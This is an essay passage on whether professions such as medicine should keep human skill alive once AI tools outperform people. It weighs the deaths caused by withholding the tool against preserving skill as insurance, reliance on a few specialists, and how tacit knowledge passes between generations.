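If a machine makes better decisions than physicians, a hospital that reserves some decisions for physicians to keep them in practice will harm some patients. Even a careful reviewer can make a very accurate tool worse by overriding its correct decisions. The gap in ability may also be large. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult published cases in which a system built by a Microsoft-affiliated team diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The test exaggerates the difference, because the physicians were generalists and the researchers did not let them search for information or consult colleagues.

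The objection rules out some ways of preserving skill, such as the policy in the economic model, which would deliberately make medical advice less accurate. That policy is optimal in the model because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, in which any temporary period has no weight, so deaths while the tool was suspended would not count. Kallel and El Louadi also consider the policy politically infeasible, and recommend better ways of pooling knowledge that people have validated.

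People can preserve their understanding, however, without making the final decision for every patient. Physicians can practise on simulated cases, or choose a dose before they see the tool's plan. A hospital can let the machine decide routine cases and still employ people who study its failures. These measures require money and time, but far fewer patients would die than if hospitals withheld the tool.

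Where some loss is unavoidable, preservation works like insurance. Suppose it costs c lives a year, and that having skilled people would save L lives if the tool failed badly. If the chance of such a failure in any year is p, then preservation saves lives on average only if

p·L > c

Suppose that leaving some decisions to people, to preserve their skill, causes 10 extra deaths a year but would save 2,000 lives if the machines failed. It is then worthwhile if such a failure is likelier than once in 200 years. Nobody can estimate that likelihood well for a technology this new. As machines improve, each decision left to a person will do more harm by comparison, while failures may become less likely. For some tasks, preserving the skill will therefore do more harm than good, and the profession should let it go. This is most likely where errors are quickly obvious and do little harm, as in choosing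 an acne cream.

### Whether a few specialists would be enough

Most people cannot repair a car or purify water, and society manages because some people can. Perhaps society also needs only a small group who understand each kind of machine-generated plan. An example from Zittrain partly supports this. Banks still process trillions of dollars with software in COBOL, a 1960s programming language that most universities no longer teach, and they get by with a few people who know it. But consultants have charged firms such as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia hundreds of millions of dollars to replace such systems, so depending on scarce knowledge can be expensive.

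A small group of specialists could do much of the work of finding systematic errors. They can audit a model, discover, for example, that it fails in patients with little muscle, and tell its developer to correct every copy. But they cannot check every order as a physician signs it, so they will often find an error only after it has harmed someone.

Specialists alone could not keep a sector running during an outage either. Suppose a region needs 3,000 treatment plans a day and has 20 specialists who can each write 30 a day without software. Together they could write 600, a fifth of what patients need. Ordinary physicians would have to write the rest, which takes working skill but not a specialist's knowledge.

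The supply of specialists is also uncertain. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how beginners acquire practical knowledge that nobody can fully write down by working beside experts, the best of whom take on several beginners each. Suppose a leading engineer needs five juniors. If software takes over much of their routine work, she may need only two, and the other three find jobs with weaker engineers. Output rises at once, because the software is productive and more engineers now have juniors. But only two people instead of five learn the leading engineer's methods, so fewer people can teach those methods to the next generation.

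This can happen without any fall in the number of junior jobs, so it would not show up in employment figures. The opposite can also happen. If software lets the best engineer run three projects at once with two juniors on each, she trains six people. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but notes that there is little direct evidence on who now learns from whom. A country that plans to rely on a few specialists would at least have to ensure that the best of them keep teaching.

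Specialists are least suited to deciding what the tools are for, because they would be deciding for everyone else. A kidney specialist can tell the woman with the clot how likely she is to bleed at each dose. She should decide how much risk of bleeding to accept to avoid another clot. She does not need to know how to calculate the dose, but she needs a physician who realises that the dose in the plan already reflects a choice about that risk, made without her.
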